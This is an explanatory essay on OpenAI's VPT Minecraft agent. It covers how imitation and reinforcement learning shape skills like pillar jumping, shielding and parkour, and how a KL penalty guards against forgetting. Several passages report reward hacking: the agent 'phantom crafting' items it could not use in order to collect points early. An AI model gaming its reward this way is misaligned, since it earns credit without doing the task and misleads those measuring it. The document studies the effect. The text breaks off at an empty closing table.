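# Latent skills that reinforcement learning leaves unexpressed: pillar jumping, shielding and parkour in pre-trained Minecraft agents

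## The Minecraft agent and the three skills

Many artificial agents learn in two stages. They first imitate recordings of people doing many different things, then practise one task by trial and error for a numerical score. Imitation can leave an agent with skills that the task never requires, and it is not obvious what happens to such a skill once training rewards something else. The agent may keep the skill but have no occasion to use it, it may use the skill too rarely for anyone to notice, or the later training may erase it. These cases look the same to an onlooker, who never sees the agent use the skill.

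OpenAI trained a well-documented agent of this kind to play Minecraft, a video game set in a world of cubic blocks that the player can dig up, carry and place. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe how the agent learned from about 70,000 hours of online video and how further training then got it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires making a series of other tools first. The agent also learned pillar jumping from the videos, a trick for climbing straight up that the later training did not reward. Human players also shield themselves from attack and cross gaps with running jumps, which they call parkour, but the evidence that the agent learned either of these skills is much weaker.

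VPT is now an old agent. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes policies learned from video as the early work on Minecraft, and lists newer agents that start from a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) and learn to output keyboard and mouse actions. VPT is still useful for studying this question. OpenAI released its weights, and its pre-training used only imitation, so researchers can clearly distinguish between what it learned from people and what it learned from reward.

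### How VPT learned to play

A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action an agent could take, based on what it has observed. VPT's policy receives the game's picture, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and outputs a combination of keypresses and mouse movement twenty times a second. These are almost all the controls a person has, apart from typing text. The game also tracks what the agent is carrying, but the policy receives this information only as pixels.

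Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that demonstrators took. With *o* for an observation, *a* for an action and θ for the network's weights, training looks for the θ that minimises

Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the key that the person actually pressed at each moment. Success does not come into the formula. A player who walks into lava counts for as much, frame for frame, as one who finds diamonds, so a cloned policy takes on whatever people commonly do, useful or not.

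Cloning needs a record of the player's keypresses and mouse movements, but online videos show only the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play Minecraft and recorded both the screen and the inputs. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the inputs from the video. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe its task as comparing two frames and working out which action was needed to get from one to the other. The model can use later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task far easier than imitation. If the view rises and a block appears below, the model can infer that the player jumped and placed a block without working out why. On play it had not been trained on, the model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

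Baker and colleagues next collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They wanted only footage of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather or make everything, without channel logos or webcam pictures. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the remaining video with predicted key presses. The pre-trained model, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to imitate this labelled play in about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

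Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on the results of its own actions instead of on recordings. A program computes a number, called the reward, from what happened, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. RL fine-tuning starts this process from a pre-trained policy. Baker and colleagues used it to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item along the way.

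The starting point matters because reward can reinforce only what the policy tries. Exploration, or trying varied actions, is very hard to do at random with a keyboard and mouse. To get a single log, an agent already facing a tree has to attack for 60 consecutive actions. A policy that pressed or released the button at random would do this with probability 1/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. When Baker and colleagues ran RL from random weights, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. The pre-trained model chops trees from the start, so a reward for logs can reinforce that behavior.

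The reward function also measures only what its designers thought to include. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent learned to click on a recipe and close the inventory before the ingredients had moved into place. The item then appeared in the inventory, and the agent received the reward even though it had made nothing and could not use the item. Conversely, an agent may do something real and difficult that the reward function doesn't detect.

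### What the pre-trained model did when left to play

In a zero-shot run, the pre-trained model acts in the environment with no further training. Baker and colleagues ran the model in new survival worlds for 60 minutes (72,000 actions) at a time and averaged the game's statistics over 2,500 runs. This version of the model takes no instructions and plays as a human might.

The agent chopped trees, turned logs into planks and sometimes made the planks into a crafting table, which is needed to make most later tools. It swam, crossed uneven ground and pillar jumped. It also hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dyes from flowers, killed zombies that came out at night, and took rare items from village chests.

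The crafting table shows how faint such a skill can be. A proficient person needs about 50 seconds to make one. The contractors made 5.44 per hour of play on average, and the model made 0.19, which means that at least four runs in five contained no table. Someone who watched one run, or even three, would reasonably have concluded that the model could not make one.

Zero-shot play is also an unreliable way to compare what models have learned. Baker and colleagues also trained versions with 71 million and 248 million parameters, and the smallest did best zero-shot. It made a few wooden tools, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model made none. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building houses, the largest did best. They guess that the larger models had become too specialized to visual peculiarities of web video that the test version of the game lacks, and that a little training on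 the right visuals corrected this. They call the investigation inconclusive, and each training result comes from a single run. The largest model's zero-shot crafting also levelled off a third of the way through pre-training, but its performance after fine-tuning kept improving to the end, so the model was still learning something useful that zero-shot play did not show.

Baker and colleagues state that the model learned to swim, hunt and pillar jump, and they point to sample videos. That is enough to establish that the behaviours occur, but there are no figures like those for crafting tables. Neither the statement nor the videos show how often the model does these things, what share of its attempts succeed or how tall its pillars typically are.

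### What each skill takes, and who has seen it

VPT's policy can press every key that the three skills require. Shielding needs two entries because a player can use either a carried shield or a barrier of blocks.

| Skill | What the agent has to do | What the game has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar jumping | Look down; press "jump", then "use" to place a block underfoot; repeat | A stack of blocks and clear space overhead |
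| Shielding, with a shield | Select the shield, face the attacker and hold "use" | A shield, which takes planks, an iron ingot and a crafting table to make; an attacker |
| Shielding, with a barrier | Select blocks, aim, and press "use" until they close the way | A few blocks; an attacker that has not yet got too close |
| Parkour | Hold "forward" and "sprint"; press "jump" at the edge | A gap, a landing place and a reason to cross |

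**Pillar jumping** is the only one of the three skills that has been reported directly. OpenAI describes it as common among players, so the videos must have contained many examples. It is also easy to attempt, because the blocks can be dirt, which the model digs without any tool. A mistimed attempt does little harm, since the agent lands where it stood and can jump again. Players build pillars to get out of a hole or away from a zombie. A cloned policy might do it for the same reasons, or it might produce the sequence at odd moments because people often do it. Baker and colleagues' description of the runs does not show which.

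**Shielding** requires a shield, and crafting one takes an iron ingot. Players normally get an ingot by smelting iron ore in a furnace, after making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone with it, making a stone pickaxe, mining the ore and finding fuel. The pre-trained model got no further than the crafting table, and Baker and colleagues say it never completed the sequence for smelting iron in its zero-shot runs. It does raid villages, where some chests hold ingots, so it could craft a shield, but this would be very unlikely in an ordinary run. The model may still have learned how to use one. Players commonly use shields in survival play once they have iron, and the training videos very probably show people raising them against skeletons and zombies. This is an inference from how people play, and nobody seems to have given the pre-trained model a shield and published the results.

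**Shielding with a barrier** has no such obstacle. The model already gathers dirt, places blocks when it pillar jumps, and meets zombies at night. But no first-hand account appears to exist of a pre-trained Minecraft agent walling off an attacker. The nearest thing in OpenAI's own material is "rudimentary shelter construction", which it sometimes saw after fine-tuning the model on the house-building recordings. The model may well have learned this from the recordings, which demonstrated shelter building, and building a shelter when nothing is attacking is not a response to attack anyway. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a later agent fighting creepers, monsters that explode at close range. The agent defends itself well by retreating repeatedly to avoid the blast and striking while jumping, but it doesn't use a shield or a wall.

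The training data also gives a reason to expect the model to have only half of the barrier skill. People press nothing and leave the mouse still in about 35% of frames. Early versions of the cloned policy often idled in over 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues removed idle frames before training. A player who walls himself in and waits for morning produces mostly idle frames, so the model could have learned to build the wall and still have little tendency to stay behind it.

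There is no first-hand report of **parkour** either. The model does cross uneven terrain, but parkour needs more precise timing. An agent can hop up a one-block step with bad timing, but it will miss a running jump over a gap if it takes off a moment too early or too late. Each action lasts a twentieth of a second, so the policy has to hold the right keys together on the right few frames. VPT's design helps with holding keys together because its policy chooses among 8,641 whole combinations, and so can learn to prefer "forward, sprint and jump" at an edge. If half the players went forward and attacked while the other half went left and dropped an item, a policy that chose each key independently would mix the four actions at random.

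The training videos give less reason to expect skill at parkour. Nearly all the search terms were about survival play, many of them for beginners, and Baker and colleagues rejected any video whose title or description contained "multiplayer" or "skyblock", a variant of the game set on small islands in the air. People mostly practise parkour on purpose-built courses, often on multiplayer servers, so that footage was unlikely to be included. That leaves the running jumps that survival players occasionally make over a stream or a ravine. Label errors may have made even these harder to learn, because marking a jump key press a frame or two late hardly matters on flat ground but matters a good deal at the edge of a drop. So the model may have a rough version of the running jump but be unable to string several together, though this is a guess that a fairly small experiment could settle.

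For now, then, barrier-building, shield use and parkour are candidate skills: things the data could have taught, which nobody has been seen to confirm.

### Absent, rare, confined to unusual situations, or lost

When an agent does not show a skill, four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different about what would make it appear. It helps to split the chance of seeing the skill into two factors. For a skill that needs a particular situation, roughly,

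P(skill appears in a run) ≈ P(the situation arises) × P(the agent uses the skill, given the situation).

In a hypothetical example, one agent meets a suitable gap in one run out of 200 and jumps it 30% of the time, while another meets one in every run and jumps it 0.15% of the time. Both show the skill in 0.15% of runs, so they look the same in a log of ordinary runs, even though the first is a fairly competent jumper and the second hardly jumps at all.

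A skill is **absent** when the second factor is negligible in every situation and a little further training does not raise it. As the crafting table shows, ordinary runs cannot prove that a skill is absent, no matter how many there are.

A skill is **present but rare** when the situation is common but the agent seldom takes the opportunity. Making crafting tables is an example, because trees for wood are nearly everywhere but the model usually does something else. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new games, all drawn from the web videos it had already trained on, and it then made 2.5 times as many tables. They saw more of the old behaviours but no new ones.

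A skill is **present only in unusual situations** when the agent would use it readily but almost never gets the chance. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for smelting iron. Their model was trained on videos of players using furnaces, and they write that it "may have some latent ability to smelt iron" once everything needed is in place. But when they later fine-tuned this model with RL, the agent learned to mine ore and build furnaces and still failed to smelt. They think the model was too unlikely to smelt even when it had the materials. An agent may therefore both rarely reach the right situation and rarely use the skill there, in which case improving only one of these is not enough.

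A skill is **lost** when an earlier version of the agent had it and a later version, in the same situation, does not. Showing this requires measuring both versions. Baker and colleagues infer such a loss from one RL run that lacked the usual safeguard against forgetting. The agent got no further than crafting tables, probably because its skills for later tools had decayed while it practised the earlier ones. The pre-trained weights are still saved, so only the agent that went through the training has lost the skill.

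A latent skill, as used here, is a behaviour that a model can produce after little or no further training but rarely or never shows in its ordinary runs. The term covers both rare skills and skills confined to unusual situations. Elicitation means getting a model to show such a skill, as opposed to teaching it something new. The pre-trained model could pillar jump, though how often it did so is unknown. The effect of RL fine-tuning on this skill is unreported. Baker and colleagues list the diamond agent's notable habits as mining patterns, cave exploration and burning old wooden pickaxes as fuel. They don't mention pillar jumping, which the agent may have lost or merely not needed. For barriers and parkour, someone would have to show that the pre-trained model had the skill before asking whether fine-tuning removed it. A test of shield use would have to begin by giving the agent a shield.

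## Why reward training passes over a skill

Baker and colleagues saw pillar jumping in their largest pre-trained model, but they ran RL on the 248-million-parameter version to save compute. That model learned from the same kind of video and very probably learned to pillar jump too, though they don't mention whether it did. If it did, RL's effect on the skill depends on how the training rule works and what the reward function rewards.

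### How reward changes a policy

The rule is a policy gradient. The agent plays for a while, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ so that actions which turned out well become more likely. In its basic form the adjustment is

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Aₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ).

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction to move the weights to make the policy more likely to repeat the action aₜ. The advantage Aₜ is the reward that followed the action minus the reward the agent usually gets from that point on. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Behavioural cloning uses the same logarithm but weights every recorded action equally. In reinforcement learning, the sum includes only actions the agent itself took, so an action it never tries has no term in the sum.

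Later rewards also count for less. VPT's training multiplied a reward by 0.999 for every action of delay, which halves it about every 35 seconds of play. The network learns to estimate what the agent "usually gets" through a second output, called the value function, which predicts the discounted reward still to come. Baker and colleagues used a refined version of the rule, phasic policy gradient, which trains the value function in a separate phase and limits how far the policy can move in one update. These refinements make learning more efficient, but the basic rule is enough to explain which behaviours become more likely and which become less likely.

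For whole skills, a simplified version is easier to read. Suppose that in some situation the agent chooses among several behaviours. It picks behaviour *k* with probability p_k, and the discounted reward that follows averages r_k. The network gives each behaviour a score z_k and converts the scores to probabilities by p_k = e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The agent's average reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Raising z_k a little raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pⱼp_k, and adding up the effects on the average gives

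∂r̄/∂z_k = p_k (r_k − r̄).

This is the push that reward gives to behaviour *k*. If the agent practically never tries the behaviour, p_k is close to zero and there is almost no push, however much reward the behaviour would have earned. If the agent tries it but earns nothing, r_k is zero and the push is downward whenever the alternatives earn something. A behaviour that earns a reward can still become less likely if another behaviour earns more, or earns the same amount sooner.

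The formula treats each score as separate. In a real network all behaviours share the same weights, so strengthening one also disturbs the others.

### Skills that the agent never tries

The main RL run lasted about 1.4 million episodes (Baker and colleagues also give 1.3 million), each ten minutes of play in a new world. If a rewarded event has a fixed chance of 1 in 10,000 per episode, it will happen about 140 times in such a run. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the probability that it happens even once is about 13%.

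Even 140 times is not many. Training updated the policy in roughly 4,000 rounds of about 350 episodes each, so the event would occur in about one round in 29. In the other 28, reward would strengthen other behaviour. In practice, the chance of the event changes during training. Each rewarded success makes the next one a little more likely, and this effect can compound. Rewards for earlier steps also help, by bringing the agent more often to a place where it can try the later ones. But the chance can also shrink while the agent practises other things.

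Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, measured how much an agent's success depends on reaching the right place. They trained Minecraft agents by RL without any human demonstrations. An agent learning to collect logs could go through training without any reward because it never came across a tree. They then compared ordinary starts with starts close to the target on five skills. Starting closer helped with all five, raising success from 40% to 99% for the easiest and from zero to 44% for another. Their agents chose among a few dozen actions rather than VPT's thousands, so the percentages do not apply to VPT, but the same difficulty does, because an agent that seldom meets a gap gets little practice at jumping one.

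VPT ran into this difficulty with smelting iron. During RL from the pre-trained model, the agent obtained ore and furnaces but stalled before making any ingots. To get an ingot, it has to open the furnace, drag ore and fuel into the right slots, wait, and take out the result. The agent stalled there even though three ingots would have earned 4 points, as much as all the logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables together.

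RL had made the agent far more likely to have ore and a furnace, because the reward covers the steps that lead up to them. But it could not raise the chance of smelting the ore until the agent had smelted something. Baker and colleagues attribute the failure to smelt to that chance being too low at the start, but they give no figure for it, so their explanation is a good guess. The chance may also have started higher and fallen over the many episodes in which the agent had no ore, although they added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained policy to prevent this.

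To address this, they added a stage of imitation before RL, training the model on the early-game video described above, which covers only the first five minutes of each recording. RL from this early-game model got past the furnace and reached an average reward of 25 points per episode, against about 13 for RL directly from the pre-trained model.

| Item | Agent, share of episodes | Human players, share of episodes |
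|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The human players were also trying to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent did better than them at the first two items but much worse at the last. After finding a diamond, people made the pickaxe in about four in five episodes, compared with about one in eight for the agent. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so some of the unsuccessful episodes probably ran out of time. But the agent had also had the least practice at this step.

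It's not obvious why the remedy worked. Few players could have smelted iron in the first five minutes of a new world, so the videos probably contained little smelting. Before RL, imitating them had only made existing behaviors more frequent. The agent collected 4.3 times as many logs, made 6.1 times as many planks and did 5.5 times as much crafting overall. The most likely explanation is that an agent that is quicker with wood and menus reaches a furnace with ore sooner and more often, so it has more chances to make a rare attempt at smelting.

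A preliminary comparison suggests that being good at the early steps isn't enough. Baker and colleagues also started RL from the model that had imitated house-building. That model could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model was ahead and showing signs of smelting iron. The house-builders had worked with wood, sand, dirt and at most stone tools, so imitating them may have made smelting even less likely. Each result comes from a single run with different settings from the main one, so the comparison is only tentative.

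Crafting a shield takes an iron ingot, which the pre-trained model rarely had, so RL directly from that model also had almost no opportunity to reward shield use. The agent that learned to make iron pickaxes had ingots in most episodes, but its reward function did not encourage it to make or use shields.

### Skills that earn nothing

Baker and colleagues rewarded 15 items, which they sorted into four tiers.

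| Tier | Items, with the quantity rewarded and the points for each | Most the tier can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs (1/8), 20 planks (1/20), 16 sticks (1/16), 1 crafting table (1), 1 wooden pickaxe (1), 11 cobblestone (1/11), 1 stone pickaxe (1), 1 furnace (1) | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal (2/5), 16 torches (1/8) | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore (4/3), 3 iron ingots (4/3), 1 iron pickaxe (4) | 12 |
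| Diamond | diamonds (8/3), diamond pickaxes (8) | no limit |

They built the list by working backward from the diamond pickaxe, adding whatever each item requires. They then added coal and torches, which they expected to be useful, and a few spare logs. The fractions stop the agent from overvaluing items it needs in bulk, so all 20 planks together earn no more than one crafting table.

The table gives no reward for height, health or agility. An agent's score stays the same when it rises twenty blocks on a pillar, walls off a zombie or jumps a ravine. These feats can raise the score only if they lead to an item that the agent would otherwise have missed or obtained later.

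**Pillar jumping** would sometimes help the agent. Diamonds lie near the bottom of the world, so the agent mostly travels downward, but it sometimes needs to go up. It may have dug straight down and need to return to the surface for wood, it may have fallen into a ravine, or there may be ore high in the wall of a cave. The most common reason is probably to get back to a crafting table left at the top of a shaft. Baker and colleagues list returning to crafting tables among the trained agent's habits, but they don't describe how it got back to them. It may have pillar jumped or dug a staircase, or it may never have been far below the table. Running the released agent could show which.

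On all other occasions a pillar wastes time. A ten-block pillar takes perhaps five seconds, or 100 actions, and delaying later rewards by 100 actions reduces their discounted value by almost 10%. A pointless pillar therefore slightly lowers the agent's return, and training discourages it, strongly so when a valuable item is nearby. When the next reward is minutes away, 10% of its discounted value is very little, and reward alone might leave the habit in place for a long time.

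**Shielding**, with a shield or blocks, protects the agent from damage and death, neither of which directly reduces its reward. When the agent dies, it drops everything it was carrying and reappears near its starting place, and the episode continues. Early on, it loses a few logs. Later, the loss can be serious, because an agent that loses its iron pickaxe must make another before it can mine diamonds, and it earns no reward for the replacement. Protection is therefore most useful in the late stages, which the agent reached only after training for a long time.

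The agent probably also met few attackers during RL. Each episode lasted ten minutes, the same as daylight in Minecraft. If the worlds began at dawn, as new worlds normally do, each episode ended around dusk, before zombies come out in the open. The agent would still have met monsters in caves. The pre-trained model's test runs lasted an hour, long enough to include night, and it killed zombies in them. The shorter episodes in RL may have given the agent much less need to shield itself.

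Torches provide the closest thing to a direct observation of an unrewarded protective behaviour. A placed torch lights up its surroundings and prevents monsters from appearing there, which is partly why Baker and colleagues put torches on the list. But they rewarded the agent for obtaining torches, not for placing them, and report that the trained agent rarely placed any. This shows that the agent could learn to make a protective item without learning to protect itself with it. The pre-trained model had hardly ever had a torch to place, though, so this is not a case of RL passing over a skill that anyone had seen.

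**Parkour** would help the agent earn reward when the only tree or cave entrance within reach is across a gap, but the agent can usually walk around the gap or bridge it with blocks instead.

### Skills that lose to a quicker reward

Some of these behaviours would earn the agent some reward, but less than an alternative would. For example, a shield takes six planks and an iron ingot. Only the first three ingots earn points, and the iron pickaxe needs all three. An agent that makes a shield first has to smelt a fourth ingot before it can make the pickaxe, which delays the pickaxe's 4 points and any diamonds. The shield makes up for this delay only if it saves the agent from dying, which requires the agent to have learned to raise it in time. Until then, making a shield causes the same delay with hardly any benefit, so training would probably discourage it before the agent had practised enough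 to use shields well.

Running jumps have the same problem. An agent that jumps well saves a few seconds over walking around, but one that jumps badly falls and may lose everything it was carrying. The average reward for jumping depends on how well the agent jumps now, not on how well it could jump after practice.

Discounting makes this worse for skills whose rewards come late. According to Baker and colleagues, people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond once they have an iron pickaxe. With a discount factor of 0.999 per action, a reward 10,000 actions away keeps less than one part in 20,000 of its value. A diamond is worth 8/3 points when the agent picks it up, but only about 0.0001 when the agent finishes the iron pickaxe. That may be enough to steer the agent when there is nothing else left to earn, but any reward available within a few seconds outweighs it.

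Credit for single actions fades even faster. Training scores each action by summing how far the events after it exceeded or fell short of the value function's predictions. With Baker and colleagues' settings, the weight on those events halves about every two-thirds of a second. When a reward takes longer to arrive, credit for the action depends on the value function having learned that the agent's new position is promising. To reinforce the first jumps of a long pillar, the value function would have to predict more reward when the agent stands higher in a shaft. It is untrained when RL starts, and it can learn this only from episodes in which the agent climbed out and then obtained a reward.

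After this training, the agent seems to play as the reward table would suggest. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on a later Minecraft agent, compares several versions of VPT and reports that the RL-trained one first looked for trees and prepared to mine diamonds wherever the researchers put it. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the RL-trained VPT agent's inner workings, puts its RL training at over 230,000 hours of game time and calls its behaviour "very consistent". An observer will see little else from an agent that always starts by looking for a tree, whether or not it still has its other skills.

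#### The abandoned crafting table

Pursuing the quickest reward can also make the next one harder to reach. Baker and colleagues call such a reward deceptive and illustrate the problem with the crafting table. The agent needs cobblestone and a crafting table to make a stone pickaxe. After making a wooden pickaxe, a sensible player spends a few seconds picking up the table, then digs for stone and makes the new pickaxe on the spot. But the agent gets the reward for cobblestone fastest by leaving the table behind and digging down immediately.

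Suppose picking up the crafting table takes three seconds, or 60 actions. This delay reduces the value of the total reward for cobblestone, which is 1 point, by about 6%. An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has gained nothing from picking up the table to offset this loss, so training on reward pushes it to leave the table behind. It then has plenty of stone at the bottom of a shaft but no table to craft with, so it is less likely to discover the reward for a stone pickaxe.

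Pillar jumping would be useful here, since the agent has a stack of blocks and the table is directly above. The skill could lead to a stone pickaxe and everything that depends on it. But if the agent has four planks left, as it may, it can make another table where it stands. And if it has learned from people to take the table along, it doesn't need to climb. Dharna and colleagues report that the pre-trained policy often helped with deceptive rewards because people tend not to leave behind tools they will need. Both of VPT's RL runs that started from pre-trained models and used the usual safeguard against forgetting made stone pickaxes.

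#### Phantom crafting

The glitch described earlier, which Dharna and colleagues call phantom crafting, is a second case of a deceptive reward. The agent closes the inventory too soon and receives an item it can't use. It gets the same point for a phantom crafting table as for a real one, but sooner. However, it can't place the phantom table, so it can't make a wooden pickaxe. The reward covers only one table, so making a real one afterwards earns nothing in itself.

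Whether the phantom wins depends on what the agent would have done with a real table. Say that making a real one takes 40 actions longer, and that an agent which goes on to make a wooden pickaxe does so 200 actions later. (Both numbers are invented.) If *q* is the chance that it does go on, then

phantom table: 1
real table: 0.999⁴⁰ + *q* × 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96 + 0.79*q*.

The real table is worth more only if *q* is above about 5%. Counting the stone and iron tools that could follow would lower the threshold, but an agent that almost never makes a pickaxe after a table is still better off with the phantom. This agrees with the explanation from Dharna and colleagues, who argue that once an agent reaches the later items often enough, the glitch loses it more reward than it gains, and the agent stops using it.

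They add that phantom crafting did not occur in RL from the early-game model, and they attribute this to that model's stronger tendency to make real tools. This is plausible, but the difference cannot have been large in absolute terms, because the early-game model also got no further than crafting tables in its ordinary runs before RL.

The two accounts of RL from the pre-trained model disagree about how far the agent got. Dharna and colleagues write that it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and that the researchers hypothesized phantom crafting was the main reason. They mean a wooden pickaxe, since they say the agent lacked the table needed to make one. Baker and colleagues report that it learned everything up to iron ore and furnaces. They attribute its failure to smelt to a low starting probability and don't mention phantom crafting when discussing the result. The accounts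 also differ about the early-game model. Dharna and colleagues describe it as trained only on the first few minutes of play, but Baker and colleagues trained it on all the video first, then on the early-game portion.

The earlier account of how far the agent got is more convincing. Baker and colleagues plotted the items that the agent obtained during training, and the final reward of about 13 fits what they report. The wood and stone tier is worth 8 points and iron ore another 4, which leaves about 1 for coal and torches. Phantom crafting could have inflated the count of tables and pickaxes, but not of iron ore, which has no crafting recipe and which a player can mine only with a real stone pickaxe or better. Dharna and colleagues published their account four years later, in a collection of anecdotes. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so there is no reason to doubt that the glitch occurred.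 It may have stopped an earlier run that Baker and colleagues did not publish, or someone may have misremembered where the agent got stuck.

The glitch might account for the smelting failure. A furnace has a recipe, so some of the agent's furnaces could have been phantoms, in which case the agent would have received the reward for them but had nothing to smelt in. This is speculation, and nobody has reported it. Phantom items do not register as crafting events in the game, so comparing the number of furnaces crafted with the number obtained would show whether any were phantoms.

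## How reward training erases skills, and what preserves them

An agent can stall because it never discovers the next step, which is how Baker and colleagues explain the failure to smelt iron. It can also stall through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had while learning something else. Here, the agent loses the ability to take the next step while practising the steps before it. This can happen in two ways, with pillar jumping mainly vulnerable to one and shield use to the other.

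### How an unused skill decays

The agent could pillar jump at almost any point in an RL episode instead of taking rewarded actions such as chopping trees, so training shifts probability from pillar jumping to those actions.

This decline slows as the skill becomes rarer, because the agent has to try a behaviour before training can discourage it. Suppose a skill has probability *x* and reward 0, and the only competing behaviour has reward 1. Under the formula for how reward changes a behaviour's score, the skill's score falls at the rate x(1 − x) and the other's rises at the same rate. When *x* is small, the skill's probability then shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to x². Going from 2.5% to 1.25% therefore takes about twice as much training as going from 5% to 2.5%. Practical training methods rescale their updates, which can speed this up, but a skill that earns no reward may still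 remain at a low probability for a long time.

Shield use mostly escapes this competition, because the agent hardly ever holds a shield. Its problem is that the weights that would make the agent raise a shield also make it chop trees. Suppose training updates the policy for action *a* in situation *s*, with advantage *A* and learning rate η (the size of the step). The weights move by ηA∇log π(a|s), so for another action a′ in another situation s′ the effect is roughly

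Δ log π(a′|s′) ≈ ηA ∇log π(a′|s′) · ∇log π(a|s).

The product on the right is rarely exactly zero, so practice at trees changes what the agent would do with a shield. This can improve or worsen its shielding. Failures at s′ would produce corrections, but if the agent no longer encounters s′, the changes accumulate.

This drift harms long skills most. If an agent gets each action in a 100-action skill right 99% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in 37% of attempts. If drift lowers its accuracy on each action to 95%, it completes the sequence in 0.6% of attempts.

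### VPT without its safeguard

To counter forgetting, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy:

penalty = ρ · KL(π_pretrained, π).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over actions, KL(P, Q) = Σₐ P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)], which is zero when P and Q are identical. The weight ρ sets how much the penalty counts against reward.

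The penalty also helps the agent explore. RL often includes an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability evenly over all actions so that it keeps trying different ones. Random actions achieve little in Minecraft, so Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with the KL penalty. Under the penalty, an agent that has no reason to prefer one action over another does what a person might do.

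To test the penalty, Baker and colleagues ran RL from the early-game model with ρ set to zero, which is the run without a safeguard mentioned earlier. Progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items that the early-game model could already get before RL. Those items earn at most 4 points, while the agent trained with the penalty reached 25. Both agents started from the same weights, so the starting model must have had enough of the later skills for RL to reinforce them. Baker and colleagues therefore attribute the stall to forgetting, probably of how to make a wooden pickaxe.

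This is a reasonable conclusion, but the comparison changed the learning rate as well as the penalty. At the normal learning rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues tried five learning rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the normal one. They suspect that the penalty prevents any single update from changing the policy too much, especially early on, when the value function is still untrained. The failure at the normal rate looks like damage from oversized updates, since the early-game model collects logs unprompted and the first eight earn a reward.

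They also list no entropy bonus for this run, so removing the penalty apparently left nothing to keep the agent exploring. The agent may have lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe, or it may have settled on collecting wood and making tables and stopped trying anything else. Giving the stalled agent and the starting model the same table, planks and sticks would help distinguish these possibilities, but Baker and colleagues don't report such a test.

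Later papers treat the result as settled. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training robot models, cites it as a case of training collapse caused by forgetting. "Collapse" is too strong, because the agent's reward levelled off. The paper's more general point is that forgetting is a particular danger when the reward covers only a narrow part of what the pre-trained model can do, and this fits VPT well.

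### How much of a skill the penalty keeps

Baker and colleagues found that a high weight on the penalty for departing from the pre-trained policy stopped the agent from pursuing reward properly, while a low weight failed to protect its skills. They therefore started the weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, so after about 4,000 rounds it had fallen to 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027. This was meant to protect skills before the agent had found a reward for them, then let it maximize reward even if it moved far from the pre-trained policy. Skills that never earn a reward therefore lose most of their protection by the end.

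A one-step example shows how much protection there is. Suppose the pre-trained policy uses a skill 5% of the time and a rival behaviour 95% of the time. The skill earns 0 and the rival earns 1. If the trained policy uses the skill with probability *x*, its average reward is 1 − x, and training looks for the *x* that maximizes

(1 − x) − ρ [0.05 log(0.05/x) + 0.95 log(0.95/(1 − x))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

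−1 + ρ [0.05/x − 0.95/(1 − x)] = 0, or ρ(0.05 − x) = x(1 − x).

With ρ = 0.2 this becomes x² − 1.2x + 0.01 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = (1.2 − √1.4)/2 ≈ 0.0084, so the skill drops from 5% to about 0.84%. With ρ = 0.027, it drops to about 0.13%.

The order of the two policies in the KL term affects how strongly it protects old actions. VPT's version weights each action by how often the *pre-trained* policy takes it. As the new policy's probability for one of those actions approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so training can't remove the action completely. Language-model training commonly uses the reverse, KL(π, π_pretrained), which weights each action by how often the *new* policy takes it. This mainly discourages new actions that the pre-trained policy rarely takes. Abandoning the 5% skill adds only −log 0.95, or about 0.05, to the divergence.

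With the reverse order, the best policy multiplies each old probability by e^(reward/ρ) and rescales the results to add up to one. For ρ = 0.2,

x = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95e⁵) ≈ 0.00035,

or about 0.035%. An observer would see the skill once in about 2,800 opportunities, compared with once in about 120 under VPT's version.

The reward gap of 1 is arbitrary, and real reward scales differ. If the rival earns only 0.01 more than the skill, both penalties preserve most of it:

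| Penalty | Gap 1, weight 0.2 | Gap 1, weight 0.027 | Gap 0.01, weight 0.2 | Gap 0.01, weight 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
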